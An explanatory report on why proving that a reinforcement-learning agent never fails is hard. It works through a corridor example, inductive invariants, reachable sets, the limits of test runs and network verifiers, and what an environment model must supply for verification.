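# Why it is hard to prove that a reinforcement-learning agent never fails, and what the environment model must supply

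## What it means to prove that an agent never fails

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number, the reward, which measures how well it is doing. Training gradually changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward it can expect. Agents trained this way play Go and chess better than any human, and engineers want to use the method for driving, robots and energy systems, where a single bad action can do serious damage.

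Training leaves the agent with a fixed rule for choosing actions. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to settle questions such as whether the agent can fail from any of the starting situations its designers allow. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the proof must cover the environment as well as the rule, because whether an action is a mistake depends on what the environment does next.

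### The agent and its environment as one system

To illustrate these terms, suppose an agent moves along a corridor and x is its position. There is a wall at 10, and the agent fails only if x is 10 or more. At each time step, the agent moves forward by 1 if x is below 8 and back by 1 otherwise.

The *state* of a system consists of the quantities that, together with the action, determine what can happen next. In the corridor, x is enough. A car's state must include speed as well as position, because two cars at the same spot with different speeds end up in different places. The *policy*, usually written π, is the agent's learned rule for mapping what it observes to an action. In practice it is often a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, but in the corridor it is just π(x) = +1 if x < 8, and −1 otherwise. The *dynamics*, f, is the rule that gives the next state from the current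 state and the action, in this case f(x, a) = x + a.

Policy and dynamics together form a *closed loop*, in which each acts on the other step after step. If sₜ is the state at time t, then

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, start from the same equation and point out that once the policy is fixed, the action is no longer a free choice, so the current state alone determines the next one. Following the equation from one starting state gives a *trajectory*. For example, from 6.5 the corridor agent goes to 7.5, then alternates between 8.5 and 7.5 forever.

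### The safety property

Let S₀ be the set of allowed starting states and U the set of unsafe ones. The *safety property* is the claim that

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≥ 0, sₜ is not in U,

or, in symbols, ∀s₀ ∈ S₀, ∀t ≥ 0: sₜ ∉ U. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give it in this form for a robot that has to steer around obstacles, with the collision states as U. In the corridor, U is every x ≥ 10, and S₀ will be the interval [0, 9), which includes 0 and stops just short of 9.

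Most of the difficulty comes from having to cover every starting state and every time step. The interval [0, 9) contains infinitely many starting positions, and the number of time steps is unlimited. Some verifiers prove a weaker claim, that sₜ stays out of U for t up to a fixed number of steps H, called the *horizon*. If the dynamics allow several next states, for instance because of wind or a slippery floor, one starting state has many trajectories and the claim has to cover all of them.

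Refuting the property takes much less than proving it, because one *counterexample* is enough. A counterexample is a starting state and a finite trajectory from it that ends in U. Mitra (2026), in *Principles of Safe Autonomy*, a lecture course at the University of Illinois, separates safety in this sense from liveness, the claim that something good eventually happens. An agent that stands still at 0 forever satisfies the corridor's safety property but never does anything useful.

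### Why a high score or a low failure rate is a different claim

Training aims to maximize expected total reward, which is an average over starting states. This average can be high even when the safety property is false. Suppose the corridor agent may start anywhere in [0, 10), and training has left a small flaw in its policy: between 9.5 and 9.501, it moves forward instead of back. If the agent starts in that interval, it hits the wall on its first move. It never reaches the interval from any other start, because a forward move from below 8 lands below 9, and so does a backward move from below 10. If starting positions are uniformly random, the agent fails once in ten thousand attempts on average. With one point for each step that ends short of the wall and attempts of 200 steps, its average score is 199.98 out of 200. The safety property is still false, with 9.5 as a counterexample.

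Even a failure rate of exactly zero would not prove that the agent never fails. If the agent failed only when started at 9.5, a random start would hit that point with probability zero, but the claim "for every s₀" would still be false.

Something similar happens with policies that researchers have trained. *VESPA* (2026), a paper on repairing unsafe policies, looks at cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The agent earns reward at every step until it reaches an unsafe state, so the reward matches the safety requirement as closely as it could. Six policies chosen for their high scores had near-maximal average reward, but the verifier could not confirm that any of them was safe for 200 steps. The paper gives the same explanation as in the corridor example, that scores come from sampled starts and the many good attempts hide the few starts that end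 badly. Averaging can therefore produce the gap even when the reward is well designed.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports the same gap with failure rates. The team trained more than 250 agents to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles, and kept the five best. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but for each of them a verifier found an input on which the policy picks an unsafe action. The verifier examined only the network, so this result does not show that the agent would ever meet such an input. However, in a second measurement, with no safety override in place, the same five agents had collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 percent. The next section explains why trial runs and checks of the network both fall short.

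### A proof by hand

The original corridor policy, without the flaw, can never reach the wall from a start in [0, 9). Any x in that interval falls into one of two cases.

- If x is below 8, the agent moves forward, and its next position x + 1 is at least 1 and below 9.
- If x is at least 8 and below 9, the agent moves back, and its next position x − 1 is at least 7 and below 8.

Either way, the next position is also in [0, 9), so the same argument applies at every later step. Every position in [0, 9) is below 10, so the agent never fails.

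Two lines of arithmetic have dealt with infinitely many starts and infinitely many steps. What made this possible is the set [0, 9), which is an *inductive invariant*: a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the closed loop cannot leave. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, spell this out as three conditions on a candidate set I:

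1. every state in S₀ is in I;
2. if s is in I, then the next state f(s, π(s)) is in I as well;
3. no state in I is in U.

A trajectory starts inside I by the first condition and stays there at every step by the second. The third condition excludes unsafe states from I, so the trajectory never reaches one. The proof doesn't have to consider how long the trajectory runs, because the second condition concerns a single step.

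The choice of set matters. Suppose the agent always starts at exactly 0. It visits 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, then alternates between 7 and 8. The interval [0, 8] contains all of these positions and is safe, but it fails the second condition because it includes 7.5, which leads to 8.5. The agent never reaches 7.5, but a one-step check cannot take that into account. Mitra warns his students that a failed check does not mean that the system can leave the set. One has to try another candidate, and here the slightly larger [0, 9) works. For harder systems, finding a suitable set is itself a research problem.

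Invariants can also relate several quantities instead of confining each to an interval. Mitra gives the example of a car that loses a fixed amount of speed b at every braking step. His invariant is that the number of braking steps so far, plus the current speed divided by b, never exceeds the initial speed divided by b. Each full braking step adds 1 to the first term and subtracts 1 from the second, so the sum does not change. Braking therefore lasts at most as many steps as the initial speed divided by b. Proving that the car stops in time requires this kind of bound.

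A more mechanical way to prove safety is to compute the *reachable set*, all the states that the closed loop can be in after a given number of steps. From [0, 9) the corridor agent can be anywhere in [1, 9) after one step and anywhere in [2, 9) after two. After seven steps the set has shrunk to [7, 9), and it stays the same from then on because the lower half moves up and the upper half moves down. None of these sets touches the wall, which proves safety a second time. The calculation ended only because the sets stopped changing. In many systems they keep changing, so the calculation never ends.

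### Sound, complete and exact

A *verifier* is a program that takes a policy, a description of the environment and a safety property, and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. It is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict and gives a real counterexample for every "unsafe" verdict. *Exact verification* is both sound and complete.

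Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A program that runs a thousand simulations and answers "safe" if none of them crashes always gives an answer, but it is not sound.

Most practical verifiers are sound but give up some completeness for speed. They use *over-approximation*, which replaces the reachable set with a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it and may contain more. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states U, so does the reachable set, and the proof holds. If the larger set overlaps U, the check is inconclusive, because the agent may never reach any of the states in the overlap.

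The corridor shows how such a false alarm arises. A verifier might record only that each move is +1 or −1, and not which move goes with which position. Starting from [0, 9), it must then allow for every position in [−1, 10) after one step and in [−2, 11) after two. The second interval extends past the wall, although the true reachable set after two steps is [2, 9). Zhou and Tripakis describe the same loss of information in a counter that runs from 0 to 3. At each step, a network decides whether to add 1 or reset the counter to 0. A verifier that knows only that both outputs are possible must consider adding 1 at 3, which would give 4, even though this network always resets there. To avoid this, Zhou and Tripakis record which outputs go with which states, and refine the record until the question is settled.

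Papers differ somewhat in how they use "soundness" and "completeness". Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, count a false alarm as a failure of completeness, as this report does, and treat the requirement that the program finishes as a third property, termination. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts a false alarm as a failure of soundness. The difference does not matter for an exact method. *SoundnessBench* (2024) exists because programming errors can make a verifier unsound even when its method is sound. It therefore helps to check the output independently, which is easy for a counterexample because one can follow the trajectory and see whether it ends in U.

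### The two ingredients of any such proof

Each case of the corridor proof depends on both which move the policy makes at x and where that move puts the agent. If the policy stays the same but each move carries the agent 2.5 units instead of 1, a move from 7.9 puts the agent at 10.4, inside the wall. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) write in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that "correctness of a controller is system-dependent". *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) similarly concludes that a safety argument has to follow the controller and environment together over time.

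The first ingredient, the policy, is already available as a trained, stored program. The second is an *environment model*, a description of the environment that the verifier uses in place of the environment itself. In the corridor example, the model was the formula x + a. The hand proof could apply that formula to whole intervals at once, and a later section explains what a model must contain to allow this.

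The proof applies to a model of the environment, which may differ from the real one. If the real floor is slippery and a move sometimes carries the agent further than 1, the theorem about x + a remains true, but the agent may still hit the wall. Mitra lists what his braking model leaves out, including friction, sensor error and the behaviour of the driver ahead. The proof also uses a model of the policy, which may differ from the policy that runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes attacks that exploit small numerical differences between a network as the verifier analyses it and the same network as deployed, and reports that they mislead every known sound verifier. The full corridor result is therefore that no trajectory from [0, 9) ever reaches the wall if the environment moves the agent as f describes and the policy that runs is π.

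## Why neither test runs nor a check of the network alone can settle the question

Running an agent many times and counting its failures is much simpler than proving anything about it. Checking its neural network with a verifier, without describing the environment, is also fairly simple. Both methods produce useful evidence, but neither can show that the agent never fails.

1. Failure belongs to trajectories. An action is a mistake only if it leads, sooner or later, to an unsafe state.
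2. Trajectories depend on the dynamics as well as on the policy.
3. Evidence that leaves the dynamics open in an untested state therefore cannot exclude a failure there.

Suppose the corridor agent has the safe policy from the hand proof, but the floor has a slick patch between 3.2 and 3.201. A forward move from the patch carries the agent 7 units instead of 1, into the wall. The agent fails only if it starts on the patch or exactly one, two or three units before it, which is about one start in 2,250. There is about a 98 percent chance that fifty runs from random starts in [0, 9) would all succeed, and they would then look like runs in a corridor with no patch. A check of the network would not reveal the patch either, because the policy is the same in both corridors.

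The same construction works against any set of test runs that misses an allowed starting state. Another environment can match the observed dynamics wherever the tests went, yet send the agent into an unsafe state on its first move from the untested start. Both environments fit the test record equally well, so ruling out the unsafe one requires knowledge of the environment beyond that record.

### What failure-free test runs establish

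Test runs can still limit how often the agent fails. Let p be the probability that a single run ends in failure. If the runs are independent, n of them all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and it reaches 5 percent when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This value of p is the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a small trial has had a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for that purpose. For 50 failure-free runs, the limit is 5.8 percent. If the true failure rate were that high or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs would be at most one in twenty.

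Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no side effects does not show that a drug has none.

By this rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the number rises to about 4.7 million. Bastani and colleagues reported perfect scores for their Pong-playing networks, averaged over 50 games. That record is compatible with losing about one game in seventeen. In a toy version of Pong, their verifier found that a policy that had played perfectly in tests would lose from at least one starting state.

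The limit also depends on the conditions sampled in the test runs. The flawed corridor policy of the previous section moves forward between 9.5 and 9.501 when it should move back. If every test start comes from [0, 9), no run fails, and 3/n shrinks towards zero as the runs accumulate. If someone then uses the agent with starts spread evenly over [9.4, 9.6), it fails on average once in 200 attempts. The limit holds only for starts sampled as they were in the test. Similarly, runs of 200 steps give no evidence about step 201, and runs on a dry floor give none about a wet one.

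Choosing an agent by its test record weakens the evidence further. Suppose a team trains 250 agents, each of which fails in 3 percent of runs. About twelve of them should complete 100 runs without a failure by luck. If the team picks one of the twelve and applies the rule to those same 100 runs, it gets a limit of 3 percent for an agent it selected because of lucky results. The team needs to test the chosen agent on new runs and apply the rule to those instead.

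For some applications a low failure rate is enough, and the section on randomness covers properties of that kind. The safety property here allows no failures, and 3/n stays above zero after any finite number of clean runs.

### What a check of the network covers

Unlike test runs, a network verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call this use of a verifier *step-wise verification* because it concerns a single decision of the policy. The verifier receives a network N, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and searches for an x in X with N(x) in Y. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. X contains every sensor reading close to the expected one, and "left" or "right" must score higher than "forward" for every reading in X.

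*Multi-step verification* follows the closed loop over time. The survey classifies methods by whether they are step-wise or multi-step, whether their results are certain or probabilistic, and how strong their guarantees are. A further column shows whether each method applies directly to trained reinforcement-learning policies. All but three of the methods in the main table are step-wise, and the survey calls step-wise methods the most mature tools in the field.

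One common step-wise property is *robustness*. A policy π is ε-robust at a state s₀ if it picks the same action at every state within distance ε of s₀:

π(s) = π(s₀) for every s with ‖s − s₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The corridor policy switches from forward to back at 8, so at 7.5 it is ε-robust for every ε below 0.5.

Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of their policy for the Atari game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They could not prove that the policy never loses, because they had no model of the game's dynamics. They write that they study robustness "primarily since it can be checked when the dynamics are unknown".

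The policy was a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in an action. It had 769 nodes and used seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. All the states that end at the same leaf form a box, so the distance from s₀ to the nearest box with a different action gives the largest ε for which the policy is robust at s₀. The calculation took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. A tree from an older extraction method needed 7,967 nodes to play as well and took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

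For comparison, they trained a neural network on the same seven inputs and checked it with Reluplex, a network verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and was still running after an hour on the fifth, even though it only had to locate ε to within 0.1 instead of 0.00001. The experiment shows how much easier a small tree is to analyse, but it does not isolate the effect of the verifier, because the two programs were checking different policies.

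Even a very robust policy can be unsafe. An agent that moves forward at every position in the corridor is ε-robust everywhere, for any ε, and always hits the wall. Conversely, the safe corridor policy is not 0.01-robust at position 7.995, because it switches actions at 8, only 0.005 away, even though either action is harmless there. Robustness is useful when sensors are noisy, since it shows that a small measurement error won't change the action, but it doesn't show that the action is a good one.

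### Why a single network query is already hard

Reluplex's running times are long and uneven because the number of cases it may have to check grows exponentially with the number of units in the network. Most of the networks in these experiments consist of units called ReLUs, which compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. A ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function and the query is easy. However, n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, for which 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰.

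They managed this because a verifier can often discard most combinations without trying them. There is no guarantee that it can. Katz and colleagues show this by translating a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find yes-or-no values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a ReLU can evaluate this condition as

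y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if at least one part of the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The results for k conditions add up to k exactly when all of them hold. A verifier that can determine whether the network's output ever reaches k therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

This makes the network query *NP-hard*, which means that a method that always answered it quickly would also quickly solve every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a quick method. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof, partly in how it handles inputs between 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network. NP-hardness concerns the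 worst case as networks grow, so the query may still be quick to answer for many particular networks.

Counting the unsafe inputs is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with a tiny network that has two inputs between 0 and 1. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 input pairs, or 87.7 percent, give a forbidden output. The paper's algorithm finds this number by repeatedly halving the input region until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The paper also proves that counting is *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. According to the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs for VCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark, while an approximate method mapped 90.8 percent of them in 12.8 seconds.

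The 2023 paper suggests treating the share of inputs that are unsafe as the probability of an unsafe decision. This holds if inputs are uniformly random, but in a closed loop they rarely are. For instance, an agent that follows the flawed corridor policy and starts in [0, 9) never reaches an unsafe input, but with different dynamics every run could pass through the unsafe inputs.

### Faster tools for the same question

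Current verifiers avoid much of the case-by-case search through *bound propagation*. They calculate a range for each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) outputs |x|. If x is between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range of the sum is [0, 2], although the true range is [0, 1]. If the verifier splits the inputs at 0, one term is always 0 on each side, and the calculated range is exactly [0, 1]. Splitting only where the ranges are too loose to decide the query is called *branch and bound*. The number of splits is still exponential in the worst case.

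In their survey, Marzari and colleagues compared such tools on policies for aircraft collision avoidance, cart-pole, a lunar lander and an aircraft-formation task called Dubin's rejoin. They tested whether sensor noise could change the action a policy chose, but did not follow what happened afterwards. Many tools performed similarly on the collision-avoidance benchmark. On the other policies, bound propagation increasingly outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well.

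α,β-CROWN also came first among thirteen tools in the competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck and PyRAT took second and third place. The ranking covers many kinds of network, not reinforcement-learning policies in particular. By the competition's rules, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The dynamics can enter only if someone has built them into the network or the property. Faster tools therefore answer more network queries, and the environment remains outside them. For multi-step verification, the survey found no standard benchmarks on which to compare tools at all.

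### One policy in two corridors

The previous section noted that longer moves can carry the original corridor policy into the wall. The case of 3-unit moves, where the dynamics are x + 3a instead of x + a, shows why no improvement in network verifiers can close this gap.

| | Moves of 1 unit | Moves of 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Action at 7.5 | forward | forward |
| Robustness at 7.5 | every ε below 0.5 | every ε below 0.5 |
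| Next position from 7.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Starts in [0, 9) that fail | none | [1, 2), [4, 5) and [7, 8) |

A third of the allowed starts now lead to failure, some only after several moves. From 1.5, for example, the agent goes to 4.5, 7.5 and then 10.5. From the other starts it never fails. If it starts at 8.5, for example, it alternates between 5.5 and 8.5 forever.

A verifier that receives only the policy has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. "Safe" is wrong for the corridor with 3-unit moves, and "unsafe" is wrong for the other corridor. The verifier's only correct option is to leave the question open, however much computing power it has.

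Checking the network for unsafe actions instead of robustness still requires knowledge of the dynamics, because that knowledge determines which actions are unsafe. Going forward hits the wall from 7 upwards if each move is 3 units, but only from 9 upwards if each move is 1 unit. Someone who gives the verifier the rule "never move forward from 7 or above" has therefore already worked out how far a move goes. This is a good way to use a network verifier. If the rule is right, the check can supply the policy's part of an inductive proof, but the environment's part depends on the person who wrote the rule.

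Unlike network checks, test runs can detect the change. With a third of the starts failing, a handful of runs would almost certainly expose the problem. But test runs cannot reliably expose a rare exception like the slick patch.

### Guarantees that need no formula for the dynamics

Some researchers offer *model-free* guarantees, which do not require a description of the dynamics. They are not counterexamples to the argument, because each instead relies on an assumption about the environment.

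The 3/n rule is model-free in this sense. It assumes that starts and responses follow the same probabilities in operation as in the tests.

A smoothness assumption can give much more. Suppose it is known that when the agent takes the same action from two nearby positions, it ends up no further apart than it started. In general, one assumes a constant L such that

|f(x, a) − f(y, a)| ≤ L |x − y|,

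and here L is 1. Now test a single move from each of the ten positions 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, with the original policy and 1-unit moves. All ten moves end between 1.5 and 8.5. The policy takes a constant action on each unit interval, from 0 up to 1, from 1 up to 2 and so on, and a network check can confirm this. Every position in [0, 10) is within 0.5 of a tested position with the same action, so its next position is within 0.5 of an observed one and lies between 1 and 9. The interval [0, 10) is therefore an inductive invariant, and the agent never fails.

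The ten tests and the network check give a full proof only under the assumption about L. The slick patch violates that assumption. The agent moves from 3.1 to 4.1 but from 3.2 to 10.2, so positions 0.1 apart end up 6.1 apart. None of the ten tests would reveal this. In Pong, no value of L works at the edge of the paddle, where one ball bounces back and another in almost the same place goes past. And if L is 2, an uncertainty can double at every step, growing about a thousandfold in ten steps.

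Other methods learn a safety certificate from data. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a *barrier certificate*, a function B that marks a state s as safe when B(s) ≥ 0. Each marked state must lead to another marked state, so the marked states serve as an inductive invariant. They fit a strict and a lenient version of B to sampled trajectories, then generate new training situations from the region where the two disagree. They aim to narrow the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the probability of a violation, which hold with a chosen level of confidence.

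Their theory assumes that trajectories sampled in training are representative of those in operation, and that every allowed start is safe, which is part of what a proof would have to establish. They argue that an unsafe start can be removed from the set, but one has to find it first. They note that earlier work that learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes (a statistical method for estimating values between measurements) requires domain-specific knowledge.

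Exhaustive testing comes closest to a proof from runs alone. Suppose the corridor has only whole-number positions and the agent may start anywhere from 0 to 8. Nine one-move tests, one from each position, show that the agent always lands on a position from 0 to 8, so it never reaches the wall. This works if position is the complete state and the same move from the same position always has the same result. If the agent sometimes slips, or if its speed also matters, repeating a test could end somewhere else. When both conditions hold, the nine results form a complete table of the dynamics under this policy, which is an environment model.

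## What an environment model must contain before a policy can be verified

A table was enough to model the corridor with whole-number positions. A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so its environment model cannot be a table. The model also needs several components that the corridor model did not.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe the closed loop with three formulas. For a single agent they amount to

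sₜ₊₁ ∈ τ(sₜ, aₜ),  oₜ = obs(sₜ),  aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ).

Here τ gives the set of possible next states, obs gives what the agent observes in a state, and the policy may use everything the agent has observed so far. If τ always returns a single state, it is the function f of the earlier sections. A set of starting states completes the description. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also specifies the disturbances, the length of a time step, the horizon and the unsafe states.

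### States and starting states

It is easy to leave something relevant out of the state. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied agents that follow another car along a single-lane highway. They used KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that a car that obeys a rule about distances never hits the car in front, however long the trip. They then checked trained networks against that rule.

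In the written specification, the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, braking lowered a reference speed by one notch, and a separate control program moved the car's actual speed towards the reference. A car travelling at speed 10 with a reference speed of 20 therefore sped up to 15 when the agent braked. The effect of braking depends on the reference speed as well as on position and speed, so the state should include all three.

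If the policy has a memory, its contents belong in the state too. Hosseini and colleagues verify recurrent networks, which carry numbers over from one decision to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions at different times. Their verifier tracks the environment's state and the network's memory together and needs the possible starting values of both.

If the set of starting states is too small, the proof does not cover some situations in which people will use the agent, such as a start at 9.5 with the flawed corridor policy. If the set is too large, the property may be false whatever the policy does. Prebet and colleagues exclude starts from which no driver could avoid a crash. For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the agent's car can always brake at 5 m/s², and the car in front may brake at up to 8 m/s². A car with speed v that brakes at rate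 b stops after v²/(2b), which is 90 metres for the agent and 56.25 metres for the car in front. The agent therefore has to start more than 33.75 metres behind, plus the length of a car.

### Dynamics and disturbances

For every reachable state, the model must give all the states that could follow the policy's action. Nobody knows the reachable states in advance, so the model usually covers a larger region. If the agent can reach a state that the model doesn't cover, a sound verifier has to assume that anything could happen next, including failure. A verifier that ignored such states could miss dangers like a slick patch in a corridor.

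Disturbances are the influences that the agent does not control. Akinwande and colleagues include them in the formula for the next state:

next(s) = { s + (F(s) + B u(s) + ε) δ : ε ∈ E }.

F(s) is the rate at which the state would change by itself, B u(s) is the effect of the agent's controls, and δ is the length of the time step. The disturbance ε can be anything in the set E. If E contains only zero, the model leaves out disturbances such as wind and slip. If E has no limits, any state can follow any other and no policy is safe, so someone has to supply bounds on E.

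On the highway, the main disturbance is the other driver. In Prebet and colleagues' model, the car in front can switch at any time to any acceleration between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration, which covers much more than the driver's usual behaviour. They trained one network in a simulator where cars in front rarely made emergency stops. When they tested it with a car in front that made an emergency stop, and with the agent's own brakes at their weakest, the agent crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. All of these runs began in states from which timely braking would have prevented the crash.

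### Observations, unsafe states and time

A policy acts on its observations, so the verifier needs the map from states to observations. Suppose the corridor agent's sensor reads 2 units too low. The agent then moves forward until its true position is 10 and hits the wall from every starting position, even though the policy and the floor are unchanged. For an agent with a camera, the observation is an image, and a later section discusses the problem of describing which images can occur in a given state.

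The unsafe set must be a set of states, so the state must contain whatever the safety property depends on. On the highway, the cars' positions are enough to define a collision, because two cars collide if their positions are less than a car's length apart. If the property concerns the agent's decisions, such as never accelerating near a crossing, the state must also record the decision. Akinwande and colleagues allow the unsafe set to change from step to step, which suits an obstacle that moves on a fixed schedule.

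The last component is time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second. If the model describes only the car's position at every tenth of a second, the car can pass through an obstacle 1 metre wide between two of those positions. Prebet and colleagues avoid this by describing the motion between decisions with differential equations, and they prove that the cars stay apart at every moment. In their model, decisions need not be evenly spaced, but the agent reacts at least once every T seconds, and the distance rule allows for the longest wait. If T is one second, the rule requires 30 metres more distance for holding a speed of 30 metres per second until the next decision than for braking at once.

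Simulators usually replace differential equations with small time steps, and the size of the steps can affect the result. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 m/s² stops after 40 metres. With *Euler's method*, a simulator treats the speed as constant during each step and lowers it only at the end, so the simulated car needs 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 metres with a hundred. Prebet and colleagues had proved that an emergency stop by the agent's car was safe, but they found 181 crashes in one simulation and 40 in another that happened despite such a stop. They traced these crashes to Euler's method because the crashes disappeared with finer steps.

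### Why the dynamics must work on whole sets

Suppose a verifier has all these components, but the dynamics come as a program that returns the next state for one state and one action. It can follow individual trajectories, which amounts to testing. To cover infinitely many states, it has to apply the dynamics to a whole set X and obtain

f(X, a) = { f(s, a) : s ∈ X },

or a larger set that certainly contains this one. The hand proof for the corridor did exactly that when it used x + 1 to turn [0, 8) into [1, 9).

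A formula makes it possible to calculate where a whole set of states can lead, because every operation in it has a rule for sets. Suppose a car's position x is between 0 and 1 metre and its speed v is between 20 and 30 metres per second. After a tenth of a second its position is x + 0.1v. The smallest possible value is 0 + 2 and the largest is 1 + 3, so the car is between 2 and 4 metres. This calculation covers every combination of position and speed in those ranges. Running a simulator on the extreme cases would also give 2 and 4, but would not rule out that some combination in between ends up outside that range. If the next state were x², for example, simulating from −1 and 1 would give 1 both times and would not show that 0 leads to 0.

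A verifier can also use the formula for f as a constraint and search for a state s in X whose next state, f(s, π(s)), is in the unsafe set U. If a solver proves that no such s exists, no state in X leads to failure in one step. This method also needs the formula for f, although it never calculates f(X, a).

### Deterministic, known, simulable and analytic

People often call an environment "known" or "fully specified" when they mean only that they can run it. These terms can refer to four different properties.

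- An environment is *deterministic* if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.
- It is *known* if someone has a complete statement of the rule that produces the next state.
- It is *simulable* if a program can return a next state for any given state and action.
- It is *analytic* if formulas or tables describe its dynamics in a form that a verifier can evaluate on whole sets of states.

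A verifier needs the environment to be analytic, and none of the other properties guarantees that. For example, a sealed machine can be deterministic even if nobody knows how it works. An analytic model also need not be deterministic. The highway model's formulas cover all of the infinitely many choices the other driver has at every moment, whereas a simulation run follows only one at a time.

Pong for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, has all of these properties except a usable formula or table for its dynamics, which verification needs. Researchers run the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console's processor executing the game's machine code. The emulator is deterministic, since the same memory contents and joystick input always produce the same next frame, and anyone can run it millions of times. The dynamics are known in a sense, because the machine code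 determines them completely. However, the emulator contains no formula for where the ball goes next. The ball moves as a long series of instructions reads and changes the console's 128 bytes of memory. Those bytes can have 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents, or about 10³⁰⁸, which is too many to list in a table.

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their Atari Pong policy never loses, because they had no formula for the game's dynamics. They point out that most verification tasks require dynamics for the same quantities that the policy uses, which in their case were numbers describing the ball and paddle. They consider it reasonable to assume that such dynamics are available, since engineers have equations for most real robots, including the walking robot ATLAS.

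### What each form of dynamics makes possible

The form of the dynamics determines which methods a verifier can use and how strong an answer it can give.

| Form of the dynamics | Method | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finite table | Enumeration of all transitions | Exact, even for unlimited time |
| Piecewise-linear formulas | Satisfiability or mixed-integer solving | Exact up to a fixed horizon |
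| Polynomials | Sum-of-squares programming | A proof if the search succeeds, otherwise no verdict |
| Other closed-form nonlinear formulas | Enclosures | A proof if the enclosure avoids the unsafe set, otherwise often no verdict |
| Simulator only | Search for failures | Counterexamples in the simulator, but no proof without further assumptions |
| Learned neural network | Verification of policy and learned dynamics together | A proof about the learned network |

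With a finite table, the verifier follows every transition from the starting states and records each state it reaches. There are finitely many states, so the search eventually ends. The method becomes impractical when the table gets too large. Ten quantities with a hundred values each give 10²⁰ states.

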